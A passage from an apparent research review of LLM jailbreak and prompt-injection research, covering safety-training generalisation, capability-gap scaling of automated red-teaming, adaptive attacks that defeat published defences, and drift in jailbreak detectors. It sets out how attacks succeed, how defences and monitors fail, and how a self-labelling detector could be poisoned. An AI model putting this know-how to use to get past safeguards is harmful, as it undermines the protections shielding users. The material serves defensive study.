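Removing every sign of bad intent from a request also changes what a model can reasonably infer. Suppose the café owner asks for twenty glowing reviews of a tavern in a video game. The owner may plan to post them with the names changed, but a game writer could send the same request, so the model would have to refuse both. Golchin and Wetter did not measure how many harmless requests a model would have to refuse to block the rewritten attacks. Some of the answers they describe are much more worrying, such as a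 detailed plan for a disinformation campaign, and refusing those requests might be justified even if the model also refused some harmless ones.

The rewrites worked on models from many companies, so Golchin and Wetter also infer that developers' private training data contain the same triggering cues. This inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Xue and colleagues offer stronger evidence about the cause because they controlled the training data, though only for small models.

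### Copying good answers or comparing better with worse

The training method may also affect what a model learns. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, while preference optimisation, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains it on comparisons between better and worse answers. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) compared open models trained in these two ways, using attacks that add an optimised string of nonsense to a request.

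On plain harmful requests, several fine-tuned models were almost as safe as the preference-trained ones, but they did much worse under attack. After 100 steps of optimising the attack string against each model, the attack success rate had risen by at least 40 percentage points for most of the fine-tuned models, but had not risen for two preference-trained models, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B. One of the fine-tuned models had learned from Llama2-7B-Chat's answers and copied its refusals, but not its resistance to attack.

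These models also differed in their training data, and some of the preference-trained ones had been through extensive red-teaming. For a controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, one with each method. The two copies were about equally easy to attack. The model may have been too small to benefit from preference training, and the data may also have been at fault, since many of HH-RLHF's preferred answers were harmful. The advantage of preference optimisation could therefore come from better data or larger models. Preference optimisation also gives no general protection against unfamiliar wording, as GPT-4o's results on past-tense requests show.

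### Teaching the policy behind the refusals

A developer could instead teach a model why it should refuse. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that a model trained on labelled examples has to work out the underlying rules for itself, and may get them wrong. OpenAI's alternative starts with a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, that has had no safety training. The process then has four steps:

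1. Add the relevant part of the written safety policy to each prompt, and record the model's reasoning and answer.
2. Filter the results with a second model that can see the policy.
3. Remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using scores from a model that can see the policy.

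OpenAI reports that the resulting model, o1, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests, and that the training generalised well to unfamiliar situations. In one published example, o1 decodes a request written in a simple letter-substitution cipher, recognises that it asks for help with something illicit, and refuses. Wei and colleagues had found that GPT-4 mostly gave unclear answers to requests in this cipher, and had predicted that a later model might read it. Reasoning may reduce mismatched generalisation because the model turns an unfamiliar input into plain words before deciding what to do. But a single example chosen by the developer is weak evidence of how often this works.

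The past-tense attack is a more independent test. It succeeded on 78% of requests to o1-preview and 84% of those to o1-mini, two early models whose reasoning OpenAI had also trained on its policies. Under the stricter judge, the success rate was 50% for both. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that the models often acknowledged the possible harm in their reasoning, then answered anyway because the question was about history. In those cases, the models misjudged how much the harm mattered. Their answers tended to be less specific than other models', and some would have been of little use to an attacker.

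Experiments on open models also support training on reasons. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) found that models trained to reason from written guidelines resisted unfamiliar attacks significantly better than models trained to refuse directly. The directly trained models had enough knowledge to recognise these attacks but did not use it consistently. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) studied how models stop refusing some harmful requests after training on harmless science and maths problems. Adding a small number of examples of reasoning from safety policies, drawn from a set of 1,000, restored the refusals. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), reinforcement learning gave better safety results than fine-tuning on written examples of safety reasoning.

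Golchin and Wetter's results don't settle how well this approach works, because they turned reasoning off or set it low wherever a model had the option. Training on general good conduct might also help. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model on conversations that called for traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The model improved on 44 of 53 evaluations and became harder to push into harmful behaviour, but most of the evaluations measured things like deception and bad advice, not refusals.

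Safety training that teaches reasons still usually starts from known attacks. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) took its first 1,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and two other existing collections. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) targets surface wording more directly by training a model to respond to a jailbreak as it would to the plain request inside it. The test used new requests but the same kind of jailbreak as the training, so it can't show whether the method works against other kinds.

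*Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) first trains models on trick questions that are easy to get wrong when read hastily, rather than on attacks. This made the models more resistant to jailbreaks in most settings and made later safety training more effective, but the models also refused more harmless requests. According to the paper's theory, the benefit depends on how much the changes of wording in the trick questions overlap with those in the attacks.

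## What happens when the attacker is stronger than those in the data

Most attacks in the older datasets came from crowdworkers or small models. A system that resists these attacks may later face an attacker with more ability or computing power, or one who adapts each attempt to the defence. Researchers have mostly studied these advantages one at a time.

### Success depends on the gap in ability

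The capability gap is the difference in general ability between an attacker and the model it attacks. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured its effect by having language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings. The 29 targets ranged from an open model with half a billion parameters to OpenAI's o3. The attackers were 22 open models that the researchers had first trained on about 1,500 harmful examples. The training stopped them from refusing to take part and barely changed their general ability.

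The attackers used four published methods, though not every attacker-target pair was tested with all four. PAIR and TAP revise a prompt based on the target's earlier answers, PAP draws on a list of persuasion strategies, and Crescendo works towards the harmful request over several turns. The requests were the first 50 in HarmBench. An attacker had about 25 tries at each, and succeeded if a separate automated judge rated any answer harmful. For each attacker-target pair, the researchers kept the result of the best method.

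The measure of ability was the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test in subjects from physics to law. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score. Targets became harder to break as their scores rose, and success fell quickly once a target outscored the best attacker, which scored 0.62.

For a single target, success follows an S-shaped curve as the gap changes. The curve becomes a straight line if success rates are converted to log-odds. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 75% means odds of 3. The log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds:

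logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Panfilov and colleagues converted the test scores in the same way, then fitted a line for each target:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(attack success rate) = k × gap + b

The slope k is how strongly the gap affects success, and b sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally able.

Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 0.41 and has a k of 1.45 and a b of −0.43. The best attacker scored 0.62, so the gap is 0.49 − (−0.36) = 0.85. The log-odds of success are 1.45 × 0.85 − 0.43 = 0.80, which gives a predicted success rate of 69%. For a weak attacker that scored 0.21, the gap is −0.96 and the predicted success rate is 14%.

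The median slope, leaving out four unusual targets, was 1.73, which means that each drop of 1 in the gap divides the odds of success by about 5.6. The lines fit less well for the targets that matter most, those more capable than any of the attackers. They explain only 44–55% of the variation in log-odds for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's reasoning models, compared with 77% for Llama 3.1 8B.

### What a general test leaves out

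The four unusual targets were the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B, all much harder to break than their scores suggest. Llama 2 7B and another small model, Vicuna 7B, both scored just over 0.2, yet the fitted lines give the best attacker a success rate of about 12% against Llama 2 7B and 93% against Vicuna 7B. The line for Llama 2 7B fits poorly, but that doesn't explain such a large difference.

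Panfilov and colleagues suspect that safety training was the cause. Llama 2 models are known for refusing harmless requests, and Meta appears to have trained Llama 3 8B against attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend. Intensive safety training can therefore protect a model from a much more capable attacker, although it probably also made Llama 2 less useful.

MMLU-Pro is only a stand-in for skill at attacking or defending. None of its questions requires persuading anyone, and defending depends on safety training that developers rarely describe in detail. Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in subjects such as psychology than in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers rely on persuasion, but a correlation can't establish that. A weak model trained specifically in jailbreaking might do far better than its score predicts.

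These limits affect the study's forecast about human attackers. Panfilov and colleagues gave a human red-teamer an assumed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898 and predicted that human attacks would succeed less and less as models passed that level. The decline is plausible, but its rate is much less certain for two reasons. A person's exam score may have little to do with their skill at jailbreaking, and people can reuse a trick they discover on one request, while the automated attackers started afresh each time.

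Recent evidence that seems to support the forecast comes from replaying old prompt injections, the kind of hidden-instruction attack used in Dziemian and colleagues' public competition. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, describe human red-teaming as close to saturation. Attacks from the competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But people wrote those attacks for earlier models, so the low rate is better evidence that the attacks are outdated than that people could no longer find new ones.

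### A fixed attacker runs out of failures

Suppose an attacker succeeds on 500 of 1,000 requests against a model that scores 0.60 on MMLU-Pro. The curve implies that, at the median slope and with equally good safety training, the same attacker would succeed on about 230 requests against a model scoring 0.75 and about 43 against one scoring 0.90. An attacker that had improved as much as the target would still succeed on 500. A developer who kept using the old attacker would therefore collect fewer failures from each new model, even if the model were no safer against the strongest attackers available at the time.

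Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind observed something close to this with models from 2026. In each of 100 scenarios, an agent carried out a user's task, such as booking a tutoring session. The attacker planted text in the result of the agent's last action to try to make the agent do something unrelated, such as recording someone's blood pressure. The unwanted actions were harmless in themselves, so an agent couldn't avoid them just by recognising danger. Each attack came from 16 copies of the attacking model, working in teams and sharing their notes and best attempts.

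The table gives the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded within 150 tries. The Gemini models ran without the separate safeguards that Google normally adds.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks | Gemini 4 Argon attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
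| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

Gemini 4 Argon could break a copy of itself in 13 scenarios, and in 34 when it had up to 320 tries. A developer who tested Argon with only the three Flash models would have found no failures to train on and might have concluded that the problem was solved. But weaker attackers did sometimes succeed in another set of runs, where the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each got past Argon in about 3% of scenarios.

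A target's general ability did not always protect it from attack. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash do well on standard capability tests, but even Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded against them in 91–94% of scenarios.

The experiment also tested how much old failures help an attacker. The attacking models normally started with a list of strategies that had worked against an older Gemini model. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, this list raised the success rate of the weaker attacker, another copy of Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 9% to 27%. It hardly helped Argon, which succeeded in 65% of scenarios without the list and 66% with it. When the attackers instead began with an empty list and added each new strategy that worked, the weaker attacker succeeded in 39% of scenarios and Argon in 95%. Argon apparently learned much more from its own recent successes than from attacks on an older model.

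### More computing power for attack and defence

Developers can respond by finding new failures themselves. In adversarial training, they attack the current version of a model, add the attacks and the correct answers to its training data, retrain it, and repeat. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) asked whether attackers or defenders gain more from extra computing power.

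The researchers worked mainly with classifiers built from open language models of up to about 12 billion parameters. In one task, the classifier had to decide whether an email was spam, and the attacker added a short string of text to make it answer wrongly. In each round of training, the researchers added 200 new attacks on the current model to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

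Howe and colleagues then measured how much computing power an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate as the defender used more for training. They plotted the two amounts on logarithmic scales, where a slope of 1 would mean that the attacker has to double its compute whenever the defender does. The slope was below 1 for every model size they studied, so attackers gained if both sides doubled their compute. With a hypothetical slope of 0.5, an attacker would need only about 1.4 times as much compute to keep up with a defender who doubled theirs.

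Larger models needed fewer attacks to learn from, though training them took more computing power. Overall, the balance moved towards the defender as models grew. If that continued, large models could eventually take more computing power to attack than to defend. This is an extrapolation from one kind of attack on models that are small by current standards. The comparison is also about how fast each side's use of computing power grows, not which side uses more in total, since a developer trains a model once and an attacker in this experiment had to spend computing power again on every example.

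Training on a strong attack, which uses the model's internal calculations to choose the added text, also protected models of all sizes against a weaker attack. Training on random strings helped much less against the strong attack. It cut the attack's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, and Howe and colleagues found that larger models benefited less. By contrast, in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an earlier paper from the same research group at the nonprofit FAR.AI, only the larger models became noticeably more resistant to the strong attack. It is therefore unclear whether scale helps a model learn from weak attacks.

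A small change in the attack could also defeat the training. The models had learned from attacks that added a string to the end of a text. The larger models kept most of their resistance when Howe and colleagues moved the string a little earlier, but no model did so reliably when they moved it to the beginning.

### Defences that pass static tests

Howe and colleagues trained and tested their models on attacks optimised against those same models. Developers often use static attacks instead, which are fixed in advance. An adaptive attacker revises each attempt after seeing how the defence reacts.

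*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work. One method trained a language model to attack through trial and error. Another was an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. A fourth method, which used the target's internal calculations, was less reliable, and they applied it to only one defence.

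Three of the defences were trained on example attacks, so they are the closest to reusing old failures. Adaptive attacks succeeded in every test against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and in 96% of tests against MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. In that work, only training that kept generating new attacks against the current model gave meaningful protection, and only against the types of attack used in training.

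The next table shows some results on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for testing AI agents against prompt injection. PIGuard is a filter that looks for planted instructions. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions, since planted text may have caused them. The median number of tries excludes scenarios where the search never succeeded.

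| Model and defence | Static attack | Adaptive search | Median tries to first success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no added defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The last row shows how a static test can make a defence look better than it is. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any filter tested on that model would have scored perfectly. PIGuard gave Gemini 2.5 Pro some real protection, but the agent then completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

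On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 tries, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This compares a single run of the search with a group of people, though the group usually had fewer than 500 people per scenario. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The perfect score therefore came from combining many people's attempts, which is roughly what a product open to the public faces.

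A later comparison found a smaller difference between static and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Averaged across defences, the most successful static attack against each one had a success rate of 21.7%, and the most successful adaptive attack had a rate of 41.8%. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the static attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks were too resource-intensive to run on that many and ran on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable. That choice probably widened the difference. On a second small model, the difference was 11.5 percentage points.

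### A strong attacker can still produce narrow data

If old attacks are too weak, a developer might train on attacks from a stronger attacker. To try this, He and colleagues added examples from an attacking model that had learned through trial and error. That model mostly produced variations of two templates that worked.

After Qwen3-4B was trained on these examples and on static attacks, the average success rate of unfamiliar static attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. But one unfamiliar type of attack became more successful, rising from 25.7% to 30.7%, and an adaptive search still succeeded in 40.0% of cases, down from 57.5% before training. An attacker rewarded only for success gets no extra reward for finding a second method once the first one works, so its records can be as repetitive as those of the crowdworkers who reused a template.

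Training the model to reason about whether each action served the user's request brought the two success rates down to 4.2% and 27.5%. The final version of the defence, which also rewarded the attacking model for finding new strategies, kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10% on both small models. These results agree with the evidence that models generalise better from reasons than from refusals alone, although He and colleagues changed several parts of the training at once in the final version.

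### How much a real attacker can do

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers advantages that real attackers may lack. They had plenty of computing power and often knew how the defence worked. When attacking filters, their search could also use the filter's confidence scores. Security researchers usually make such assumptions because a defence that depends on secrecy may fail as soon as someone works out its design. But a company can limit how often people use its service and suspend accounts that trigger repeated alarms. The success rates above 90% are therefore better evidence that the defences can be broken than of how often attackers will break them in practice.

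Still, neither advantage seems to have been essential. Successful searches on AgentDojo took a median of 13 to 110 tries, depending on the model and defence. Someone with a few accounts could make that many, or practise on their own copy of an open model. Knowing the defence helped, but not enormously. Against MELON on one Llama model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence and 95% with full knowledge of it.

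*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a more limited attacker, which was not told what defence it faced and was given only the success rate of each attempt. It had six rounds to improve an attack. On an agent using the older model GPT-4o mini, these rounds raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0.0% to 28.0%, and against another filter, DataFilter, from 12.6% to 33.4%. The effect was much smaller on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where success against PIGuard reached 4.6%.

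The attack's success also depended on the user's request. It got past PIGuard on GPT-4o mini 17.3% of the time when the user had specified exactly what to do, and 54.2% of the time when the user had told the agent to follow whatever instructions were in a document, such as a to-do list. A planted instruction can look like an ordinary item on such a list, so a filter has little to distinguish it by.

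Some recent work still makes claims only about static attacks. *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist prompt injection, also tried an adaptive attack, but the attacking model never received a useful signal to learn from. The paper does not count this as a success for the defence, because a failed attack can simply mean the attacker was too weak. The Flash models' failure to break Gemini 4 Argon could have the same explanation.

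The defences that held up best in Ma and colleagues' tests limit what an agent may do, so they depend less on recognising an attack. Progent restricts which tools the agent can use for a given request, and CaMeL controls where untrusted information can go. Rewording an attack does not remove these limits, and developers can set them without a collection of past attacks. But they can make the agent less useful. Progent reduced ordinary task completion by at most 7 percentage points, while CaMeL, the most effective defence overall, reduced it more than any other defence on four of the five models. Such limits also suit agents better than chatbots, because a chatbot's harmful output may be the answer itself.

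## How jailbreaks change over time and what that does to a fixed detector

A fixed detector can become less accurate even if attackers become no more skilled, because the jailbreaks in use keep changing. People abandon the ones that stop working, vary the ones that still work and share new ones. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) followed one popular family of jailbreaks and found that later versions succeeded more often, because OpenAI had started to block the earlier ones. A detector trained on the earlier versions then receives prompts that look less and less like its training data.

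### The prompts change but the correct labels don't

Let x be a prompt and y its correct label, 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for a harmless prompt. p(x) is how common each prompt is, and p(y | x) is the chance that prompt x has label y. In the kind of drift that matters here, p(x) changes over time while p(y | x) stays the same. A prompt that was a jailbreak in March is still one in December, but fewer people may be sending it. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, calls this virtual drift, and *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls it pure covariate drift. The share of jailbreaks in traffic, p(y), can change too.

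A fixed detector gets worse under this kind of drift because it is better at some types of jailbreak than others. Its false negative rate at any time is a weighted average:

false negative rate = sum over types of (the type's share of jailbreaks × the share of that type the detector misses)

Suppose a detector misses 1% of role-play jailbreaks and 40% of jailbreaks disguised as computer code. If 1% of jailbreaks use code, the detector misses 1.4% of all jailbreaks. If that share grows to 10%, it misses 4.9%, although neither the detector nor any correct label has changed. (These numbers are invented.)

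### The same decay in malware detection

Security researchers measured this decay in malware detectors years before anyone measured it in jailbreak detectors. For *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. With a random split into training and test sets, one well-known classifier had an F1 score of 0.91 out of 1. When they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next two years, it scored 0.58. A second classifier fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

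Malware comes in families of near-copies, so splitting a dataset at random puts at least one member of almost every family into the training set. In real use, a malware classifier also has to detect families that did not exist when it was trained. Jailbreaks come in families too, so a guard model's score on a random split of old jailbreaks probably overstates how well it detects new ones.

*Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023) reports that the F1 score of a classifier trained on one year of apps fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Over seven years, a classifier that was never updated missed an average of 38% of malware. When analysts labelled 200 new apps a month for retraining, the best earlier method missed 14% and the paper's own method missed 9%.

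### Ten months of jailbreaks

Wagner's group then did a similar study of jailbreaks, *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025). The best data would be real traffic from a chatbot provider, but researchers can't get it because of privacy rules. The group instead built a dataset from public sources, with about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023.

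About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreak templates, each with a gap for any harmful request, and voted on whether they worked. The site no longer exists, but the researchers recovered 76 usable templates and a record of their votes from 188 Internet Archive snapshots. They used the votes to simulate which templates people would have tried each day.

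The simulation has two types of user. Novices pick a template with probability proportional to its net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). Experienced users follow trends, so they pick a template with probability proportional to how fast its net votes are rising. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks, each equally likely to come from a novice or an experienced user. The invented example below uses three templates.

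| Template | Net votes | Rise per day | Novice picks it | Experienced user picks it | Expected share of the day's jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old favourite | 300 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Established | 150 | 5 | 30% | 25% | 27.5% |
| Newcomer | 50 | 15 | 10% | 75% | 42.5% |

Roughly 900 more jailbreaks came from JailbreakHub, a dated collection from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing sites. Its labels were unreliable, so the researchers checked and relabelled the prompts and discarded about two-thirds of them. They then filled the gap in each jailbreak template with a different harmful request. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a public log of conversations from a free chatbot service.

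Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the first month of data to detect jailbreaks. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Its confidence in the hardest jailbreaks fell gradually over the same period.

The detector's performance declined much more slowly than in malware detection, but the exact figures are uncertain. The dataset has about 390 jailbreaks a month, so a 5.5% miss rate is only about 21 prompts, which may come from just a few templates. The result also varied between training runs. Over the whole period, the detector caught an average of 95.8% of jailbreaks, plus or minus 2 percentage points.

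### Retraining a detector on its own labels

The obvious remedy is to retrain the detector regularly on new prompts, but paying people to label them all would cost too much. Piet and colleagues used human labels for only the first month. Each week after that, the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers added them to the training data as if every label were correct. They then trained a new detector on everything collected so far and used it to label the next week's prompts.

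The retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the same as a detector retrained every week on correct labels. In the last month, it still caught 99.7%, compared with 94.5% for the detector that was never retrained. Retraining monthly worked just as well over that period.

A detector can learn from its own labels if jailbreaks change slowly, because most new jailbreaks are then close enough to old ones for it to label them correctly. Training on those examples helps it recognise the slightly different jailbreaks that appear the following week. The dataset probably makes this easier, because each JailbreakChat template appears about 40 times on average, with a different request each time. A detector that recognises a new template once or twice can therefore learn to catch its later uses.

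### Where self-labelling breaks down

The method depends on having enough labelled data at the start. With one week of labelled data instead of a month, the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 0.3%, also starting from one week of data.

| Retraining | With the detector's own labels | With correct labels |
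| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Weekly | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Monthly | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Every two months | 95.5% | 99.6% |

Retraining less often gives jailbreaks more time to change between rounds, so the detector makes more labelling mistakes and then trains on them. With two months between rounds, self-labelling no longer helped. At a false positive rate of 1%, even weekly self-labelling was slightly worse than leaving the detector unchanged (97.5% compared with 98.0%).

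Piet and colleagues also tried to save computing power by retraining on only the prompts the detector was least sure about. Starting from a full month of labelled data and with a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 99.8% of jailbreaks when retrained on all the prompts, 97.8% when retrained on the least certain half, and 96.8% when retrained on the least certain tenth. The detector that was never retrained caught 98.0%. They ran most of these variations only once, so the small differences may be noise.

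In malware detection, choosing the uncertain cases is standard practice and works well. Chen and colleagues chose the apps their classifier was least certain about, but assumed analysts would label them. Uncertain cases are the most informative if someone else supplies the right answer, but a detector is also most likely to get them wrong by itself.

Malware researchers call the resulting failure self-poisoning, in which wrong labels enter the training data and produce more wrong labels (*ADAPT*, 2025). DroidEvolver, an early self-labelling system for Android, had this problem, and *MORPH* (2024) found that the updates to its successor lowered the F1 score by 2.65%. According to *LFreeDA* (2025), the errors spread rapidly when drift is severe. This is one reason for alternatives such as rapid response and *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which update a defence from a few examples of a new attack.

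The size of the model Piet and colleagues retrained also mattered. TinyLlama, about a third the size of the main detector, improved only from 93.5% to 94.6% at a 1% false positive rate when retrained on its own labels, but reached 99.7% with correct ones. The main detector got worse with its own labels when only its final layer was trained.

### What the error rates mean in ordinary traffic

Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are jailbreaks, and the average error rates from the experiment hold.

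| Detector | False positive rate | Jailbreaks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 0.1% | 95.8 | 100 | 49% |
| Retrained on its own labels | 0.1% | 99.7 | 100 | 50% |
| Fixed | 1% | 98.0 | 999 | 9% |
| Retrained on its own labels | 1% | 99.8 | 999 | 9% |

At the stricter threshold, retraining cuts the missed jailbreaks from about four to fewer than one, but it doesn't reduce the false alarms. If the threshold were loosened to allow ten times as many false alarms, the fixed detector would catch only two more jailbreaks, and the retrained one would catch almost no additional ones.

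The table also points to a problem with self-labelling that the experiment could not reveal. In JailbreaksOverTime, one prompt in six is a jailbreak, so a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% mislabels only about 20 harmless prompts, alongside nearly 3,900 correctly labelled jailbreaks. In the example, half of the prompts labelled as jailbreaks would be harmless, and a detector retrained on those labels might learn to flag more and more ordinary prompts. Pendlebury and colleagues had warned about this kind of unrealistic ratio in malware research.

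The real ratio is hard to know. While cleaning the WildChat sample, Piet and colleagues found 54 hidden jailbreaks among almost 20,000 prompts, or about 270 in 100,000. They may have missed some, because they manually checked only the roughly 1,200 prompts that a small model had given a toxic answer to.

### Testing whether a prompt unlocks other requests

Self-labelling can't help much with an attack that looks nothing like the old ones. For these, Piet and colleagues developed active monitoring, which ignores what a prompt looks like and tests what it does. A template that gets a model to answer one harmful request will usually work for others too. The method has four steps:

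1. Check the chatbot's answer with an automated moderation tool, and continue only if the tool flags it as harmful.
2. Have a language model separate the prompt into a reusable template and the harmful request inside it.
3. Put ten other harmful requests into the template, each asking for a different type of harm, and send the results to a small test model.
4. Count the types of harm in the answers, and call the prompt a jailbreak if there are at least five.

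Counting types of harm, rather than harmful answers, avoids mistaking a single-use trick for a reusable one. Suppose the café owner's play request goes through these steps, and the test model writes fake reviews whatever new request is put in the template. All ten answers are harmful, but they all involve the same type of harm, so the prompt counts as a single-use trick.

Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that obtained a harmful answer, and 81.5% of all attempts, at a false positive rate of about 1%. It performed worse than the retrained detector, but it needs no training or labels, and its performance stayed constant over the ten months.

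The researchers then tested both methods on AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attacks that were not in the dataset. Both add computer-optimised text to a harmful request. The table shows the share of attacks caught, counting only those that obtained a harmful answer.

| Unseen attack | Active monitoring | Retrained detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 79% | 14% |

When active monitoring missed an attack, it usually failed at the second step, because the language model could not separate the template from the request when part of the prompt was nonsense. The method also misses jailbreaks written for a single request, and it acts only after the chatbot has produced an answer.

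Automatically combining the two methods helps little on familiar jailbreaks. Together they caught 99.9% at a false positive rate of 1.1%, compared with 99.8% at 1% for the retrained detector alone. In the traffic example, that is roughly a thousand extra false alarms for each extra jailbreak caught. Active monitoring seems better used to find new types of attack for analysts to examine, as Piet and colleagues suggest. The analysts could then add confirmed examples to the detector's training data.

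A more recent method looks for new attacks in groups of prompts. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) compare a model's internal state on the last ten attack prompts with its state on attacks from each known source. If no known source explains the group well for three prompts in a row, the system raises an alarm and sends all later prompts for stricter review. This detected 46% of new sources, and a version using the full history detected 65%. Combining either version with an existing guard added 7 to 10 percentage points to the share of originally successful jailbreaks caught. The method assumes that every prompt in the stream is an attack, so in ordinary traffic something else would first have to pick out the attacks.

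### Reasons to doubt that drift is always slow

The most important limit of JailbreaksOverTime is that the people who posted jailbreaks in 2023 were trying to get past ChatGPT, not the detector. Piet and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody adapts to the detector. *Trident* (2026) describes how malware authors, by contrast, often submit drafts to public detection tools and revise them until nothing raises an alarm, which may be part of the reason malware detectors decay so much faster. An attacker who could do this with a self-labelling jailbreak detector would send it only prompts that it labels harmless, and the detector would then add them to its training data with that label.

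The choice of prompts probably made the task easier too. Almost every jailbreak contained a harmful request from one fixed pool, so that part of the prompt did not drift, and a detector could sometimes recognise the request even when the template was new. The jailbreaks and harmless prompts also came from different websites. Pendlebury and colleagues warn that a classifier may learn such differences instead of the ones that matter.

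The dataset covers only single messages, and only jailbreaks that work with many requests. Piet and colleagues believe most jailbreaks in use are of this kind. Yet they removed 1,036 of the 2,674 JailbreakHub prompts because they were long stories written to get one kind of explicit content. Jailbreaks that lead up to a harmful request over several turns could change over time in quite different ways.

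Votes are also an imperfect measure of use, though it's less clear which way this biases the result. The researchers treated each JailbreakChat template as new on the day its votes peaked, which makes new templates seem to arrive more suddenly than they did. On the other hand, some jailbreaks circulate privately before they reach a public site. *Do Anything Now* (2023), the study behind JailbreakHub, found that one group of jailbreaks took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites, perhaps because its users wanted to keep them secret. A provider would have faced those attacks months before they appeared in a collection like this.

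### Evidence since 2023

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on later public data, and suitable data are scarce. The newest large WildChat release runs to July 2025, but *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes that it leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, where most of the successful jailbreaks would be. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found a large increase in automated, templated prompts in that release after September 2024, which makes harmless prompts harder to compare over time too. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that people's instructions tend to become more specific over time. This drift in harmless prompts may change a detector's false positive rate even if the attacks stay the same.

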